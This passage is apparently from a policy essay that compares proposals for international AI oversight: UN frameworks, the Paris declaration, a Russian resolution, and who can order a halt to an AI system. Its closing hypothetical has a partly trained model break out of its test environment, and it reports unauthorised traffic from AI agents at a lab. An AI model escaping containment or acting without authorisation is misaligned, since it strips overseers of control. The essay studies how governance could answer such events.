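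Macron has since told the UN's AI safety summit in Barbados that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to get access to markets. This would turn a voluntary declaration into something closer to jurisdictional certification. However, France can't close the EU's market alone, because the EU makes its trade policy collectively. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries may oversee models in different ways. A company might then satisfy Japan's tests and fail France's, and governments would have to decide which result counted.

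### Rival ideas about the UN's part

According to Gill, the framework for managing AI risks that Guterres requested at the Barbados summit would be a structure to help countries build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. Citing the *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said that low-income countries have only six teams for responding to cyber incidents and similar emergencies, while high-income countries have 500.

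Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about near misses, which almost no national laws require companies to disclose. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the framework.

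The day after the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The resolution supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and affirms the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The Russian site 72news.ru, citing the news agency TASS, reported that Brazil, India and China voted for it. The vote was 79 to 57. The Russian reports list 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN, lists 47. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

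The resolution would not create an agency. The United States and the EU objected to it, but this doesn't show that European governments oppose a UN institution for AI. Russia's co-sponsors included Belarus and North Korea, and some governments may have voted against the resolution as much because of its sponsors as because of its text.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) also makes the case for a UN-centred system, in more detail. Written for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, it argues that no country can contain AI's risks alone or escape their effects, and that fragmented governance makes cooperation harder. It reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the increase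 probably reflects greater press attention.

Zeng and colleagues criticise export controls as zero-sum thinking, while Belfield would use them to make countries regulate AI. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE contributed to Zeng and colleagues' UN-centred proposal, so companies helped to shape both it and the Paris declaration.

### Starting from the job or from a single rule

A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, thinks governments should decide what an AI body needs to do before arguing about where it belongs, and then give it the necessary experts and money. The article does not rule out a UN body, but its examples of bodies that governments created quickly all come from outside the UN: the Financial Action Task Force, the OECD's framework on corporate tax avoidance, and the International Energy Agency, which was founded after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

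It supports the Finnish-Norwegian proposal but would add mandatory registers of risks, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. The technical body would be modelled on the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which prepares assessments of each country. Members approve these by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot block a report about itself if everyone else accepts it. This rule would fix a serious weakness in MIRI's draft treaty, which would let the United States or China block a finding against itself. But a country with one reliable ally on the board could still block a report about itself.

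Rosenbacke and colleagues address a different problem. They argue that companies build AI systems and outside evaluators can examine them and issue warnings, but no structure currently connects either group to someone with authority to order a stop. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while it can still make a difference.

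Their first step is small enough for one company to take alone. The company would publish the names of the people responsible for each major decision, say who can stop a system and whether anyone has tested that power, and compare the time it spends building with the time it spends checking. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop a system, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. Almost all of the fifty older mechanisms they examined began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is encouraging, but a list of well-known mechanisms is likely to leave out small first steps that led nowhere.

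| Proposal | Who sets standards | Who checks | Response to a serious problem | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Governments and perhaps a new institution | Independent evaluators; the institution enables verification | States meet | Open |
| Paris declaration | National authorities, which may recognise others' standards | Evaluators and national authorities | Companies shut down models and share warnings | Outside the UN |
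| Guterres's framework | Governments, on a common basis | Independent oversight, not yet defined | Countries report incidents and near misses | UN |
| Russian resolution | Nobody new | Nobody new | None | UN |
| IPS Journal | A new institution | An independent technical body | Emergency mechanism | Open, with models from outside the UN |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Companies disclose their own arrangements at first | An outside supervisor | The supervisor can order a stop | Companies first, then contracts and law |

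Nearly all the proposals include outside checking, but only Rosenbacke and colleagues say plainly that an outsider should be able to stop a system.

### American objections

Kratsios also told the Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." This is a good argument against giving a new agency broad powers on its first day, but a weaker one against creating the agency, because governments could learn about models by having it test them. The argument might support starting with shared tests and incident reports and adding binding decisions later.

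The American government supports some international arrangements on AI. On 15 November, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying that no nation can secure the foundations of this technology alone. The United States seems willing to cooperate in groups it leads and on subjects it chooses. A new institution might therefore be more likely to win American support if its first task helped American companies, for example by replacing several countries' tests with one.

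An agency without the United States could still write standards and inspect data centres in its member states. Its influence would depend on how much companies needed those countries' sites and customers. But its members could not inspect an American data centre or learn what a company was doing with a model there. If most frontier training stayed in the United States and China, the agency would mainly supervise the smaller share done elsewhere.

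### The narrow mandate and the missing countries

The IPS article criticises the Security Council meeting for who spoke and what they discussed. Apart from member countries' representatives, no speaker was a woman or came from civil society or the Global South (the world's poorer countries), and only Bengio came from outside the industry. The Council's mandate covers peace and security, so the meeting left out AI's effects on jobs, inequality and young people's mental health. Many Council members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

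France could reply that a narrow mandate is an advantage when the danger is a biological weapon or an AI system that nobody can control. A body that can order sanctions should probably not also decide how AI affects the labour market. This answers the complaint about subjects but not the one about speakers, because the Council could have invited the Scientific Panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, as the article suggests, without going beyond its mandate.

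Part of the problem for the call is its priorities. Its signatories mention access to scientific capacity and expertise, but the three tasks they give the institution are setting standards, enabling verification and convening meetings. A country with few AI specialists may want computing power more than a place in meetings about models it could not build. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft would profit from faster adoption, but many governments in the Global South also want it.

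The vote on Russia's resolution gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to fund a UN agency over Western objections. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions, not counting abstentions. The resolution received 79 of 136 votes, or 58%. A coalition of that size could pass a statement of principle but could not fund inspectors from the UN's regular budget. The signatories of the call are also too few, so they would need support from many of the countries that voted with Russia.

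### Whether speed requires leaving the UN

The International Energy Agency is a good example of a body set up quickly, since governments founded it about a year after the 1973 oil embargo. But its founding members were mostly oil importers that wanted protection from the same danger. Countries that build frontier AI and countries that buy it have less in common. The corporate tax agreement is a more worrying precedent. According to the IPS article itself, the effort to set a 15% minimum unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States. A body outside the UN can start faster, but it still depends on the most powerful country.

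It may also be unclear whom governments should send to an AI body. The article notes that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members have similar jobs at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries can't investigate or punish companies. One country might send a diplomat, another a technical expert and a third a trade official. The national AI institutes could fill some of these seats, but most have no power to carry out what they agree to.

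The G20 could be a compromise, because it includes the United States, China, India and Brazil but is small enough to negotiate quickly. The United Kingdom plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews. However, the G20 has no permanent staff, so it could endorse an institution but would need another organization to run it.

### Industry standards and who checks the evaluators

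Companies could also set up their own standards body, since they know the technology best and could update its rules without a treaty. The Paris declaration leaves room for this, because its signatories promise to follow standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". An authority short of experts could recognise whatever standards the companies wrote.

The companies would then have two ways to influence the outcome, since they would write the tests and supply the information on which others judged the results. They might choose tests that their current models already pass, or leave out subjects such as internal use. They could also write rules that are cheap for a large company to follow but too expensive for a new competitor. None of this requires bad faith. Engineers tend to test for problems they have already seen, and the regulator that approved the Boeing 737 MAX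 relied heavily on the manufacturer's own staff.

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the supervised banks and became legally binding only later. An industry body could likewise be a useful start if governments set a date for taking over its most important decisions. Without such a date, its members would have little reason to accept anything stricter.

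Independent evaluators are the usual safeguard, and Amodei and Altman promised in September to give some of them permanent access comparable to an employee's. This should help evaluators notice problems during training. But the Paris declaration refers to "qualified independent evaluators" without specifying who decides whether they are qualified. If a company chooses and pays its evaluator, it can hire a less demanding one next time. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore argue that a truly independent evaluator should not be paid by the company or answer to it, even when working inside its building.

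An international agency could approve the evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a common fund. It could also repeat some of their tests. If it repeated one evaluation in five, chosen at random, and these checks always revealed careless work, an evaluator that did ten careless evaluations a year would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of being caught. With three a year, the chance would fall to 49% (1 − 0.8^3). Few companies train frontier models, so each evaluator might handle only two or three of them. Random checks would then be too weak, and the agency would do better to repeat the most important tests on every frontier model.

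The agency's work would also need checking. Its members could publish its methods, let a second team repeat a sample of the tests and give companies a way to challenge the results. National institutes are the obvious candidates for the second team. But they would be a weak check if the agency had hired most of its staff from them and used the same methods, because both teams could miss the same problem.

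### The test case under a UN-linked agency and under a club

The Emirates, which host the data centre, and Germany, where the customers are, signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, but the United States, where the company is based, did not. Suppose the signatories create an agency that is formally linked to the UN and has the three tasks in the call, and that its members agree to admit inspectors.

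The alternative is a club based on the Paris declaration. None of the three governments is on the Dutch list, but several American developers are. Suppose the company has signed, Germany joins later, and the members adopt Macron's condition for access to their markets.

| Question | UN-linked agency | Paris club |
|---|---|---|
| May the training start? | The Emirates decide, using the agency's standards | The company decides, within national law |
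| Who inspects? | The agency, in the Emirates | Evaluators, with the company's cooperation |
| May the company use the model internally? | In the United States, American law decides | The company decides but must be able to shut it down |
| May it release the model? | Germany decides for its own market, after independent tests | Germany can refuse if the company breaks its promises |
| Who can order a stop? | The Emirates; the agency can only call a meeting | The company, or national authorities under their own laws |
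| Who hears appeals? | National courts, unless the treaty creates a tribunal | National courts |

Suppose the partly trained model breaks out of its test environment on day 20. The Emirates report this to the agency, which calls a meeting for day 34. The members ask the Emirates to halt the run, and the Emirates agree. By then the company has completed 29% of the training. It could copy the unfinished model to a similar data centre in the United States, where the agency has no right to inspect, and finish the remaining 82 days of training there.

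The club could react faster, because the company might use its own shutdown mechanism within hours and warn the other members the same day. But the company would also decide when to start again. If it resumed on day 25, the other members could only object and threaten to close their markets once the model was finished, on day 121. That threat would have little effect if the company wanted the model mainly for its own research.

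In both accounts, the company understands at once what has happened. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. With a similar two-month delay, the company would report the breakout around day 80. If the agency again needed 14 days to call a meeting, only 22 days of training would be left. Evaluators with permanent access might notice sooner, whichever body they worked for.

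Pax Silica, the American-led group behind the San Francisco Declaration, has more influence over this run than either of these bodies. The United States and the Emirates have signed the declaration, and the Financial Times reported that Germany was expected to follow. These governments could make further chip deliveries conditional on inspections and on a halt after a breakout. But they created the group to secure the supply of AI technology, and the declaration's published aims do not include supervising what developers train. If Washington wanted the run to continue, the Emirates would have little to gain by reporting the breakout to the group.
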